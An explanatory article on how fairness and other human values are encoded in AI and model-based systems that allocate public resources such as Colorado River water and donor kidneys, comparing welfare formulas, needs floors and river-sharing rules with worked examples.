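# Human values in AI systems that allocate public resources, and who verifies them

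## What an AI allocation system decides and where values enter it

An allocation system is software that decides, or recommends, who gets how much of a scarce resource. Public bodies use such software to allocate social housing, donor organs, hours of home care, and river water during droughts. The techniques range from simple simulations and scoring sheets to language models. Whatever the technique, people must first decide what counts as a good division and who has a claim to a share, and those choices are the human values in the system. Researchers study how these values are turned into formulas, how the formulas are implemented in software, and who checks the results.

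### One month's release from Glen Canyon Dam

Glen Canyon Dam holds back the Colorado River to form Lake Powell, on the border of Utah and Arizona. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, updates its projection of reservoir contents and releases every month. The *March 24-Month Study* (2026) lists planned releases of 500,000 acre-feet for March and 490,000 for April. (An acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre one foot deep, about 1,230 cubic metres.) Lake Powell was then about a quarter full. Reclamation was holding back 598,000 acre-feet from December to April, averaging about 120,000 a month, to keep the lake near a target of 3,525 feet above sea level, and planned to release that water later in the year.

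Holding water back favours the people who buy the dam's electricity. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Spring Runoff Projections for Colorado River Basin Worsen* (2026) explains that the turbines stop when the reservoir falls to 3,490 feet, and that below that level the dam can also pass less water downstream. The loss falls first on Lake Mead, the next large reservoir downstream, and on those who depend on it in Arizona, California and Nevada. The water was at first only delayed, but that spring the Interior Department cut the year's release from 7.48 to 6.00 million acre-feet. According to E&E News' *Interior unveils emergency plans for Colorado River*, the department acknowledged that Lake Mead would fall faster and that Hoover Dam could lose up to another 40 percent of its generating capacity by the autumn.

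To keep up Lake Powell's water level, Reclamation also ordered the release of between 660,000 and one million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge Reservoir, upstream on the Wyoming-Utah border, by April 2027. It expected Flaming Gorge to drop 35 feet. Tony Valdez, who owns a marina there, told Cowboy State Daily that he had about 12 feet of water left in his bay and had ceased operations (*Lake Powell Surges But Drawdowns Continue At Flaming Gorge*, 2026).

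The measures did keep the turbines running. In March, Reclamation projected that Lake Powell would end September at about 3,497 feet, still assuming the larger release. Trapnell (2026), in *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record*, reported from federal energy figures that it ended at 3,518 feet, even though less water had flowed in than the March forecast assumed. Then, in late October, storms that nobody could have told Mr Valdez about in the spring added about 537,000 acre-feet in a week, nearly as much as Flaming Gorge had released over several months.

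### The parts of an allocation system

The 24-Month Study is a conventional reservoir model, not an AI system. It is a useful example because the decision process it is used in has every part that an AI allocation system has, and most of those parts are public.

Designing an allocation system starts with deciding which people, groups, places or ecosystems have a claim on the resource. Counting the river as a claimant is a choice, which Congress made in the Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992. The act orders Reclamation to run the dam in a way that protects natural and cultural resources and visitor use. According to KUNC's *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* (2026), three consecutive days with the river above 60 degrees Fahrenheit should trigger a release of cold water from deep in the lake. The cold water limits the breeding of smallmouth bass,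 which eat the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. These releases change the timing of the flow and bypass the turbines, but leave the year's total volume unchanged. A system that allocated only annual volumes could not account for their effect on the chub, so its designers would have excluded the river as a claimant without ever discussing it.

Data look more neutral than they are, because acting on a forecast means choosing how much risk to take. In the Bureau of Reclamation's *December 24-Month Study* (2025), the median forecast of the year's inflow to Lake Powell was 7.04 million acre-feet, enough to end the water year (October to September) just above the 3,525-foot target. The dry scenario, with a one-in-ten chance of even less inflow, was 4.24 million. By March the median had fallen to 4.95 million and the dry scenario to 3.54 million. By June the median was 3.40 million, below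 even March's dry scenario, according to the update that Coyote Gulch's *Reclamation* (2026) reproduced. An operator who plans for the median accepts an even chance of receiving less water than planned. Planning for the dry scenario means withholding water from people downstream in most years to prepare for a bad one. Better forecasting narrows the gap between the two plans, but how much risk to take, and who should bear it, is a question about values.

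The objective is the quantity that a system is built to maximize or minimize. For a reservoir, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) lists energy production, unmet irrigation demand and flood risk as candidates. These conflict, because storing water for the irrigation season raises the lake and increases the chance of a flood. The working aim at Glen Canyon in 2026 was a lake level, which is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about. It serves some claims much better than others. Electricity generation depends directly on the lake level, while the beaches of the Grand Canyon depend on short, violent releases that carry sand downstream. Reclamation has made no such releases since 2023.

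A constraint is a limit that a system must respect even when breaking it would improve the objective. Moving a value from the objective into the constraints gives it priority over everything left in the objective. The Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework for the Colorado River on August 21, along with guidelines for 2027 and 2028. The framework in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* keeps Lake Powell's annual release between 5.0 and 12.0 million acre-feet and caps shortages in the downstream states at 3.0 million. The new two-year plan also aims to keep the lake above 3,510 feet, while the earlier rules referred to avoiding 3,500, according to KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*. Legal limits are less clear than they look in code. Arizona's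 water department warned that a release of 6 million acre-feet could breach the 1922 compact that divides the river, according to the Center for Western Priorities' *Feds pull emergency levers on Colorado River* (2026). A programmer who enters the compact as a hard limit has to choose one side's reading of it.

The policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Under the rules in force for 2026, Reclamation projected in August 2025 how high both lakes would be on January 1, then used the matching tier to set a release of 7.48 million acre-feet for the whole water year. Such a rule lets farms and cities plan ahead, but it also means that a forecast made in August still determines the release after a winter without snow, unless someone intervenes.

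Somebody can usually override an allocation system. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's (2026) minutes of a February meeting, every model scenario had Lake Powell falling below 3,525 feet at some point in the year. Officials listed their options and expected to decide in April or May, once they had newer figures. They treated the model's projections as advice and made the decisions themselves, first by overriding the 7.48 million figure. When the river passed the 60-degree mark that summer, Reclamation declined to send the cold water, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns". The previous year's cold release had cost the federal power marketer $6.1 million in replacement electricity. The written rule protected the chub and the human override removed that protection, although designers tend to think of override as the safeguard for values that the software misses. The rules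 on who may override a system, on what grounds, and whether they must give reasons are as much a part of its values as its formula.

### Four kinds of system

An optimiser searches for the allocation that scores best on a given objective within a set of constraints. Every value has to be specified before the search begins, as a weight, a limit or a welfare function, which is a formula that combines all claimants' benefits into one score. An optimiser can also return a range of options, each the best for some balance of aims, and leave people to choose among them. Hayes and colleagues think optimisers should be used this way in water management, to help the dam's operator and the representatives of those affected. Virginia Tech's *As National Drought Deepens, A New AI Model Helps Balance Water Demands* (2026) describes a model with a similar advisory purpose, which its builders designed to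 help policymakers weigh farms' water needs against those of chip factories.

Scoring and ranking tools assess claimants one at a time. They turn a person's records into a number that determines their place in a queue, their level of support or whether they are suspected of fraud. The value choices lie in what the score measures and where the cut-offs fall. Agencies have used these tools to set entitlements, not just to advise staff. In a 2026 commentary, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, recall that Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to assess how much home care disabled people should get, until courts stopped them. They argue against automation and chose cases that support their argument. The cases are also some years old, so they show that scores have determined public entitlements, but not how many agencies let them do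 so in 2026.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulation, from numerical rewards. In a typical set-up for a reservoir, described by Hayes and colleagues, the program receives a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power generated at each time step, and a negative reward for each step in which irrigation demand goes unmet. The engineer trains the program, looks at how it behaves, adjusts the numbers and trains it again until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this gives the decision to the wrong people, because the engineer has to guess both what the government wants and what a change in the numbers will do. Doubling the reward for power, for example, may not double the power generated. Shah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of AI on Hydroelectricity Over the Past Three Years*, found reinforcement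 learning in recent research on dispatching water and coordinating several reservoirs. Their review comes from an instrument maker and covers published studies, which are poor evidence of what runs actual dams.

Language models, trained on large amounts of text, take in a written case and return an answer in words. They can recommend an allocation even if nobody has written down an objective, in which case the values come from the training and the wording of the request. Governments' plans for them centre on agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own. The United Arab Emirates has made the largest promise so far. In April 2026 its prime minister announced a plan to move half of the government's sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the AI as being "for autonomous execution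 and decision-making", but also quotes him calling AI a partner "to support decisions", so it is unclear whether the AI will decide or advise. The announcement does not list the services that make up the half.

The UAE has built something smaller. According to Dubai Protocol, it launched four agents at a later government retreat, including one for procurement and one for tax audit. Neither of those two divides a scarce resource among claimants. When Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reported on a workshop for officials, they were still working on the technology and data infrastructure. Under the plan, the government will assess ministers on how fast they adopt the new systems, a measure Ramos and Stojmenova Duh dismiss as a vendor's yardstick. Speed of adoption is easy to count, but a ministry could score well on it while dividing benefits badly.

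In the documented cases, AI in water systems is still mostly advisory. Tacoma Power, a public utility in Washington state whose largest hydroelectric project can supply more than 151,000 homes, uses machine-learning forecasts of river flow that a private company updates every two hours. NASA (2026), whose satellite data feed the forecasts, describes the utility as using them alongside stream gauges, snow stations and its operators' judgment. Machine learning has therefore entered at the data stage, and people still decide how much water to release. This example covers only one utility and one river basin, so it doesn't establish how water systems in general use AI. Even a formally advisory forecast can heavily influence decisions when operators trust it every day.

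### Encoding, choosing and verifying

Three problems recur here, and solving one does not solve the others. The first is encoding, which means turning a value into something a machine can apply. For example, "Protect the native fish" became "60 degrees for three consecutive days", which is precise and usable but covers only the harms that come with warm water.

Choosing whose values to encode is a political matter, and on the Colorado River that choice is openly disputed. The agreements among the states expired on October 1, 2026, and the federal government is running the river until the states reach a new one. Nevada is suing over the federal plan. In FOX 13 News' *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?* (2026), Utah's river commissioner argues that the upstream states have nothing left to give because a lack of snow has already cut their supply, and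 the speaker of Utah's House says that the downstream states have so far escaped such cuts. A flawless optimiser would not help the states, because they disagree about what it should optimise.

Verification means checking whether the running system does what its specification requires, and someone other than the builder needs to do it. At Glen Canyon, both the temperature threshold and the river's temperature were public, so a radio reporter could establish that the condition for a cold release had been met and that no release had followed. If the same protection had existed only as one weight among many in a learned policy, or as a tendency in a language model's answers, the reporter would have had no threshold to check the decision against.

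## Turning a principle of fairness into a formula

Designers usually encode a principle such as "everyone counts equally" for an optimiser as a welfare function. Economists and philosophers have proposed many such functions, which differ in when one person's gain makes up for another's loss.

A small example shows how far apart they can be. An agency has 66 units of water to divide among three farmers. It asked each farmer how many points of benefit a unit of water brings. The berry grower answered 3, the wheat farmer 2 and the hay farmer 1. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each unit helps as much as the one before, although on real farms the first water in a dry summer usually does the most good.

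### Four formulas

Write u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ for the benefits of the n claimants. The utilitarian sum is

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Maximizing total benefit rests on the moral idea that a point of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Each unit of water does the most good on the berry farm, so the berry grower gets all 66 units and the other two farmers get nothing, for a total benefit of 198. If each extra unit did less good than the last on every farm, maximizing the total would usually spread the water more widely, but only because that raised the total.

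Maximin scores an allocation by the benefit of whoever does worst:

min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

The idea behind maximin, usually credited to the philosopher John Rawls, is that gains to people who are better off cannot justify a worse position for those at the bottom. In the example, maximin gives the farmers 12, 18 and 36 units, so each gains 36 points. The total falls to 108 points, and more than half the water goes to the farm that gains the least per unit.

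Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the benefits:

u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

A small transfer raises the product when it increases one person's benefit by a larger percentage than it reduces another's. Here the product is 3 × 2 × 1 times the three amounts of water multiplied together. It is greatest when the amounts are equal, so each farmer gets 22 units and the total benefit is 132. A weighted version raises each benefit to a power that reflects the claimant's rights. If the farmers hold rights in the ratio 1:2:3, the formula becomes u₁ × u₂² × u₃³ and the shares become 11, 22 and 33 units.

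The Gini index measures inequality, so an agency would try to make it small. It adds up the differences between all pairs of claimants, counting each pair in both directions, and divides by 2n times the total benefit:

Σ|uᵢ − uⱼ| ÷ (2n × Σuᵢ)

According to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), part of its appeal is that it meets the Pigou-Dalton condition, which requires that moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one never make the score worse.

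| Formula | Water for berries, wheat, hay | Benefits | Total benefit | Gini index of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 66, 0, 0 | 198, 0, 0 | 198 | 0.67 |
| Nash welfare | 22, 22, 22 | 66, 44, 22 | 132 | 0.22 |
| Nash weighted by rights | 11, 22, 33 | 33, 44, 33 | 110 | 0.07 |
| Maximin | 12, 18, 36 | 36, 36, 36 | 108 | 0 |

The Gini index makes a poor objective by itself. The maximin allocation scores a perfect 0, but so would an agency that poured away half the water and left each farmer with 18 points. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) traces the problem to the division by total benefit, which means the index doesn't reflect how large that total is. The paper instead uses a generalised Gini function, which sorts the benefits from worst to best, multiplies each by a weight that decreases in that order, and adds the results. With equal weights it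 ranks allocations as the sum does, and with all the weight on the worst-off claimant it becomes maximin, as *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out. Weights in between can produce allocations that a designer would probably not expect. For three people, the weights that correspond to the ordinary Gini index are in the proportion 3, 2 and 1, with the worst-off first. Applied to the farmers, they give 26.4 units to berries, 39.6 to wheat and none to hay, so the worst-off farmer gets nothing despite having the largest weight.

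The formulas also lead to different allocations of organs. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) considers four patient-donor pairs, where either pairs 1 and 2 can swap or pairs 2, 3 and 4 can make a three-way exchange. Pair 2 can take part in only one exchange, so the programme has to choose or draw lots. To maximise the sum of the patients' chances, it must always run the three-way exchange, and patient 1 never gets a kidney. Under maximin, it tosses a fair coin, which lowers the average from 3 transplants to 2.5. Under Nash welfare, it runs the three-way exchange two times in three.

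In this case the Gini index selects the same lottery as maximin. In another example from Chang and colleagues, it selects the same lottery as the sum, guaranteeing six patients a transplant and giving a seventh no chance. The formulas produce different lotteries when a fairer lottery means fewer transplants. But Chang and colleagues also prove that all these formulas produce the same lottery if a programme uses only two-way swaps and always makes as many as possible.

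Nash welfare has its own weakness, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If one patient has no possible match, every lottery scores the same. Chang and colleagues avoid this by leaving out any patient whom no exchange could include. The step is mathematically harmless, but it removes the hardest-to-help patients before the fairness calculation begins.

### A floor under basic needs

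None of these formulas guarantees that anyone has enough water to drink. A basic-needs floor guarantees this by adding a constraint for each claimant, xᵢ ≥ mᵢ, where xᵢ is the water the claimant receives and mᵢ is the minimum. A human right to water has this form, since people who assert the right claim that no quantity of berries justifies taking away a household's water. Giving household water a large weight in the objective cannot express that claim, because a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh any finite weight.

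Suppose the household on each of the three farms needs 10 units, and the formula guarantees that amount as a floor. Maximizing total benefit now gives the farms 46, 10 and 10 units, and the total falls from 198 to 168. The wheat farmer's floor accounts for 10 of the lost points and the hay farmer's for 20. A floor of 22 allows only one allocation, and a floor of 23 allows none, since three times 23 is more than 66. The software can then only report that no solution exists, and a person has to decide whose minimum won't be met. An agency that adopts a floor therefore also needs a rule for years when it can't provide that minimum to everyone.

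*Value-based Resource Matching with Fairness Criteria* (Adiga, Marathe and colleagues, 2024) adds minimums of this kind to a model of water trading in the western United States. Water rights there go by seniority, so in a drought the authorities supply the holders of the oldest rights, and other farmers have to buy water from them. The goal is to find the trades that add the most crop value while giving certain buyers a minimum number of units. When the minimums are set for individual buyers, a computer can efficiently find the best set of trades that meets them, if any set does.

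Minimums for groups, such as all the small farms in a district, are much harder. Adiga and colleagues show that finding out whether a set of trades can satisfy every minimum is in general NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the market grows. Their algorithm for groups makes some choices at random and meets the minimum only on average, so a group entitled to 100 units might get 98 in one draw and 102 in another. That may be acceptable for irrigation, but people expect a right to drinking water to guarantee the minimum every time.

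They also point out that floors can reduce the total benefit by any amount, depending on the case, and in their simulated markets the benefit fell as the floor rose. This is an objection to careless floors more than to floors in general. A floor set at what a household needs to live takes little water from irrigation, but one set at what a farm needs to stay in business can determine most of the allocation before the optimiser runs.

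### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

The calculations so far used the farmers' points as reported. If the hay farmer scores more generously, writing 10 where she wrote 1, maximizing the sum gives her all 66 units, even though her fields and hay are the same as before. Maximin instead cuts her share from 36 units to about 7.1, because she now seems to need very little water to reach the same benefit as the others. The berry grower then gets about 23.6 units and the wheat farmer 35.4. Nash welfare still gives each farmer 22 units, because the new scores make the product ten times larger for every possible allocation.

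The choice of formula matters wherever claimants report their own benefits. A farmer gains by exaggerating how much water helps her if the formula maximizes the sum of benefits, and by understating it if the formula maximizes the smallest benefit (maximin).

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) collects results from social choice theory that explain the pattern. The results start from two conditions. If everyone is better off under one allocation than under another, the first must rank higher. The ranking of two allocations must also depend only on people's benefits under those two. Which formulas meet these conditions depends on how far benefits can be compared between people, and the paper distinguishes four levels of comparability.

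*Ordinal level comparability* means that the agency can tell who is worse off but not by how much. The ranking of allocations must therefore stay the same when the same order-preserving change of scale is applied to everyone's benefit. For example, replacing every farmer's benefit with its square root changes the allocation that maximizes the sum from 66, 0, 0 to 33, 22, 11, but the maximin allocation stays at 12, 18, 36. With a mild extra condition about equity, maximin is the formula that this level of comparability supports.

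*Cardinal non-comparability* means that each person's scale has its own unit and its own zero. The agency can say that a farmer's second unit of the resource helped that farmer as much as the first, but it can't compare benefits between farmers. The hay farmer's switch from 1 to 10 is such a change of scale. No formula meets both conditions under this assumption. If the agency relaxes the condition on other options and fixes one benchmark outcome, it can apply Nash welfare to each person's gain over that benchmark.

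The choice of benchmark is also a value judgment. Suppose the wheat farmer also has a well worth 30 points. If the agency counts only what each farmer gains compared with having no river water, the well doesn't affect the shares and everyone gets 22 units. If it counts the well as part of the wheat farmer's benefit, the shares become 27, 12 and 27.

*Cardinal unit comparability* means that a point is worth the same to everyone, but the agency does not know how well off each person was to begin with. The sum, weighted or unweighted, can be used at this level. It depends only on gains, so the well does not affect it, whereas maximin would cut the wheat farmer's share from 18 units to about 7.

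*Cardinal full comparability* means that everyone's benefit is measured with the same unit and the same zero. This allows many formulas, including blends of the average benefit and the benefit of the worst-off person. Blending two formulas does not necessarily produce a compromise between their allocations. In the example, the berry grower gets everything until the weight on the worst-off farmer reaches 5/11, about 45 percent, and above that point the allocation jumps to maximin. A minister who chose 40 percent as a compromise would therefore get the same allocation as the pure sum gives.

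Shilov and colleagues warn that engineers often assume full comparability without noticing. The same mistake can appear in reports. Switching from maximin to maximizing the sum raises the farmers' total benefit from 108 to 198, or 83 percent. If both totals include the well's 30 points, the rise is 65 percent, although the change in water allocation is the same. When starting levels are unknown, such percentages are meaningless, and an agency can only compare one improvement with another.

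The theorems do not determine how comparable benefits are, and Shilov and colleagues accept that a government may decide this politically. Refusing to compare benefits also has consequences. If a village wants water to drink and a golf course wants it for its greens, non-comparability with equal rights leads to equal shares, though most people would say they can compare those two benefits. An agency that chooses Nash welfare because it distrusts comparisons will usually need a floor as well, and setting one reintroduces comparison in the cases where hardly anyone doubts it.

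For irrigation the case for non-comparability is better. What a farm gains from water depends on its crops, its soil and the rain, and regulators can't measure these well enough to rank one farm's gain against another's. Shilov and colleagues therefore choose Nash welfare, with each farmer's water rights cᵢ as the exponent. Let farmer i receive xᵢ out of a total X and gain qᵢ per unit, compared with receiving no water. The agency maximises the product of all the terms (qᵢxᵢ) to the power cᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of terms cᵢ log qᵢ + cᵢ log xᵢ. The parts that contain qᵢ are the same for every allocation, so they cannot affect the choice. At the best allocation, shifting a drop of water from one farmer to another brings no improvement, which requires cᵢ ÷ xᵢ to be equal for all farmers. The shares are therefore proportional to rights:

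xᵢ = X × cᵢ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Authorities in many countries already divide irrigation water this way, and the derivation gives them a reason for it. The farmers' benefits cancel out of the formula, leaving little besides the rights, so whoever set the rights has in effect decided the allocation.

### Sharing a river by axioms

If rights decide so much, it makes sense to look for principles that assign them directly. *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2024) does this without measuring benefits. In its model, countries lie in a line along a river, and some water enters the river in each. A rule turns these inflows into rights. It must hand out all the water and cannot give a country water that enters further downstream.

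Three competing principles come from international disputes. An example with the three farms on one river shows what they imply. The berry farm is farthest upstream and the hay farm farthest downstream, and all 66 units enter the river at the berry farm.

- *Absolute Territorial Sovereignty* lets each party keep whatever enters on its own land. The berry grower keeps all 66 units, as under the sum, though now because of where the rain fell and not because berries pay.
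- *Unlimited Territorial Integrity* entitles those downstream to the flow. The authors read it as dividing each inflow equally among everyone below the point where it enters, which gives 0, 33 and 33.
- *Territorial Integration of all Basin States* treats the water as common property. One version divides each inflow equally among the party where it enters and everyone below. Each farmer gets 22 units, the same as under Nash welfare. The authors name it the Shapley rule, after a concept from game theory.

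Martínez and Moreno-Ternero choose axioms, general conditions that a rule should satisfy, and prove which rules satisfy them, instead of choosing among rules by their results. They start with three axioms: doubling every inflow must double every share; extra inflow in one place must not change anything upstream; and downstream countries with equal inflows must gain equally from that extra inflow. A large family of rules satisfies all three. In these rules, each country keeps some fraction of its own inflow, and the rest is split equally among the countries downstream.

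A fourth axiom narrows the family, and the result depends on which one the parties pick. *Balance* requires that when water enters in only one country, that country gets the average of what the countries downstream get. Only the Shapley rule satisfies it. *Equal treatment of equal source inflows* requires two rivers with the same inflow at their topmost source to leave the same amount there. It leads to compromises between the first two principles, in which every country except the last keeps the same fraction of its own inflow. *Order preservation* requires that an upstream country with at least as much inflow as a downstream one gets at least as much water. It leaves only Absolute Territorial Sovereignty, under which a country without tributaries of its own gets nothing, even though the axiom sounds the mildest of the three.

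The axioms are short statements that negotiators can accept, reject or vote on. The proofs show what follows from them, so negotiators can't consistently endorse a pleasant-sounding condition and reject its consequences. But an axiom can look better than it is. In a later paper, the same authors call the condition on equal sources questionable because it ignores how many countries lie downstream and how much water they have.

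They tried the rules on the Nile, using United Nations data on inflows and withdrawals, and scaled the withdrawals slightly to add up to the total inflow. The figures below are in cubic kilometres a year.

| Country | Inflow, and right under Territorial Sovereignty | Actual withdrawal | Right under Territorial Integrity | Right under the Shapley rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 16.8 | 5.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
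| Uganda | 16.2 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| South Sudan | 17.6 | 0.7 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Sudan | 65.3 | 28.1 | 18.4 | 45.9 |
| Egypt | 0 | 81.0 | 83.7 | 45.9 |

Egypt takes about 70 percent of the Nile's water, under treaties that date back to colonial times, but contributes none. The compromise rule closest to how the water is actually used lets each upstream country keep only 6.8 percent of its own inflow. Uganda and South Sudan take even less than the rule most favourable to Egypt would give them.

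Ethiopia is missing from the table. The model needs countries in a single line, and the Blue Nile, which flows out of Ethiopia, joins the main river from the side, so the model credits its water to Sudan. A later paper by the same authors, *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (Martínez and Moreno-Ternero, 2026), corrects this by crediting Ethiopia with 52.6 cubic kilometres and Sudan with 0.7. Sudan's right falls from 65.3 to 0.7 under Territorial Sovereignty and from 45.9 to 31.2 under equal sharing. Ethiopia, which had no rights in the earlier paper, would keep a third of its inflow under equal sharing, about 17.5. The way the model represented the river made more difference to these two countries than any argument about axioms could have.

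The 2026 paper also studies geometric rules, under which each country keeps a fraction of all the water that reaches it and passes on the rest. If the fraction can differ between countries, such a rule can reproduce the present division of the Nile, with Uganda keeping about 2 percent and South Sudan 1 percent. This match is not evidence of fairness, because rules with separate fractions can reproduce any physically possible division.

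Neither Nile exercise takes account of population, and a rule based only on inflow and position may put water where it does little good. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero answer that rights can be traded after they are assigned. Suppose the farmers start with 22 units each and each point is worth a dollar. The hay farmer can sell her 22 units to the berry grower at 2 dollars each, earning 44 dollars instead of 22, and the berry grower comes out 22 dollars ahead. The water ends up where it is most productive, as under the sum, but the hay farmer has been paid for it. The argument depends on a working market and willing sellers, and Adiga and colleagues note that some farmers prefer to farm even when selling would pay better.

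### Rights, history and sacred places

Many people object that this approach leaves out what matters most in a water dispute, such as a treaty, a history of dispossession or a sacred river, because these do not seem to be amounts of benefit to anybody. The objection is correct for welfare functions. Once an agency accepts the conditions in Shilov and colleagues' paper, together with a technical requirement of continuity, the ranking depends only on people's benefits. Two allocations must then rank equally if each person benefits as much from one as from the other, even if one honours a treaty and the other breaks it.

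A fairness formula does not have to be based on benefits. The river-sharing rules assign rights based on geography alone. A formula can also include a treaty as a constraint, or a recognised entitlement as an exponent in weighted Nash welfare. A river can even be a claimant. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River the legal rights of a person, in recognition of the Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river, and their historical rights to its land and waters. The Global Commission on the Economics of Water describes the case in *Partnerships, property rights, and contracts for more water justice*. An allocation system could represent such a river's claim as a minimum flow that the system may not trade away, without putting a price on what the river means to anyone.

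This reply works for values that people can state as an entitlement or a limit. History is harder, because someone has to choose which history counts. The Global Commission reports that many countries recognise existing water use, and that many Indigenous peoples lost their water rights under colonial rule and are fighting to regain them. If an agency sets the exponents in weighted Nash welfare from the official register of rights, the allocation will reproduce the register's proportions exactly, including the effects of dispossession. Trade doesn't correct this, because the people who lost their rights have none to sell. The formula can implement restitution once someone has decided on it, but it gives no grounds for that decision.

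Sacred value is the hardest to express as a formula. The Commission describes state allocation as largely an exercise in calculation, modelling and forecasting, which tends to ignore other ways of knowing about water. Some people who hold a sacred duty may accept a minimum flow as a translation of it, and others may find it insulting. Only they can say whether the number stands for what they mean, because nothing in the formula can show it. If they refuse any number, the agency can still take that stretch of river out of the optimisation and negotiate over it directly. In a severe drought, the protected flow and the drinking-water floor may then add up to more than the water in the river, and the software will again find no solution.

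## From a formula to decisions made over years

The formulas in the previous section divide a known amount of water once. A reservoir operator has to decide every month how much water to release and to whom, without knowing how much will flow in next, and saving water for later means refusing it to someone now.

Before an agency can use maximin to rank plans that span several years, it has to decide what to apply maximin to. Suppose the three farmers share 66 units of water this year by maximin, which gives each of them 36 points. Next year the river will bring either 66 units again or only 22, with equal chances. If the agency hands out all the water each year, every farmer gains 36 points now and either 36 or 12 next year. If it stores 22 units, every farmer gains 24 now and either 48 or 24 next year. If the agency applies maximin to this year alone, it hands out everything, because 36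 is more than 24. If it applies maximin to each farmer's average total over the two years, the plans tie at 60 points. If it applies maximin to the worst year that could happen, it stores the water, because 24 is more than 12.

### The period that fairness covers

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) distinguishes three ways to judge fairness over time. Instantaneous fairness applies to each allocation separately. In the paper's example, Alice gets a doughnut because she benefits from it slightly more than the other person. If the same choice comes up every day, she gets every doughnut. Perfect recall counts everything each claimant has received. Discounted recall does too, but gives older allocations less weight.

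Discounting keeps the running total within bounds. Without it, the total grows without limit, and a learning program keeps receiving numbers it has never handled. The moral drawback is that whoever sets the discount rate decides how long an old wrong matters. At 10 percent a year, a shortage from 22 years ago counts for about a tenth as much as a shortage today.

Chance raises a separate problem. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a designer should apply the welfare function to each claimant's expected long-run total. Suppose two villages compete for one tanker delivery a week for ten weeks. They could take turns, or they could toss a coin in the first week and give the winner all ten deliveries. Each village expects five deliveries either way, so a welfare function of expected totals ranks the plans equally, although the coin toss leaves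 one village with nothing. If the agency instead calculates the welfare of each possible outcome and then averages the results, maximin gives 5 to taking turns and 0 to the coin toss. A lottery is easier to defend for kidneys, which can't be divided or shared in turns.

Welfare functions of long-run totals are also a poor fit for ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up a reward for each step. If one village gets a delivery this week and the other gets one next week, the Nash product of their totals is 1 × 1 = 1. But the product for each week is 0, so the weekly products add up to 0. A program trained on weekly Nash scores would therefore get no reward for alternating deliveries between the villages.

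The difficulty disappears in the special case where all claimants have the same needs, responses and starting chances. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* proves that if a designer then maximises the plain sum using a policy that ignores claimants' identities, the result is also the best one under a generalised Gini function. This holds only for expected totals, and villages of different sizes with different roads do not meet the conditions.

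### Learning with several rewards

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the aims separate while the program learns. For a reservoir it works as follows.

1. The program reads the *state*, for example how full the reservoir is and what month it is.
2. It picks an *action*, the amount of water to release.
3. A simulator works out the next state. The new volume is the old volume plus net inflow minus release, or vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + qₜ₊₁ − rₜ₊₁. The inflow q is uncertain.
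4. The simulator returns a *vector of rewards*, one number for each objective, such as power generated and irrigation demand met.
5. After many simulated years, the program has estimates of how much each policy earns on each objective, and it uses them to find better policies.

Two vectors often have no natural order. Suppose four policies score (10, 0), (4, 4), (3, 3) and (0, 10) on power and irrigation. The policy at (3, 3) is worse than the one at (4, 4) on both, so nobody has a reason to choose it. Between any two of the other three, one is better for power and the other is better for irrigation. These three form the Pareto front, the set of options in which no aim can improve without another getting worse.

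Somebody then has to decide how much each aim matters, either before or after the program searches for policies. If the agency fixes the weights first, the program returns one policy. Ritter, Corzo and colleagues (2020) recount in *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* that reservoir planners worked this way for decades. The drawback, which water researchers call policy myopia, is that officials commit themselves before they know what is possible and may never learn of an option they would have preferred. If the choice comes later, the program searches for the whole front and people pick from it. Hayes and colleagues add that the agency can then switch to another policy on the front without retraining if it changes its mind, and can explain a decision by its effect on each aim, whereas a single combined score would show only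 that the alternative scored, say, 3.451 points lower.

Anyone who chooses late can pick only from the policies that the search found. Many programs search by trying different weighted sums, and in the example above no weighted sum selects (4, 4). Whatever the weights, one of the two extreme policies scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4. Nash welfare would pick the compromise, since 4 × 4 is 16 and the extremes score zero. *FairDICE* (2025) names fairness and attitudes to risk among the things that weighted sums miss, and trains policies on curved welfare functions instead. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a welfare function during training for every set of weights it samples, so every policy on offer has been trained with a fairness formula.

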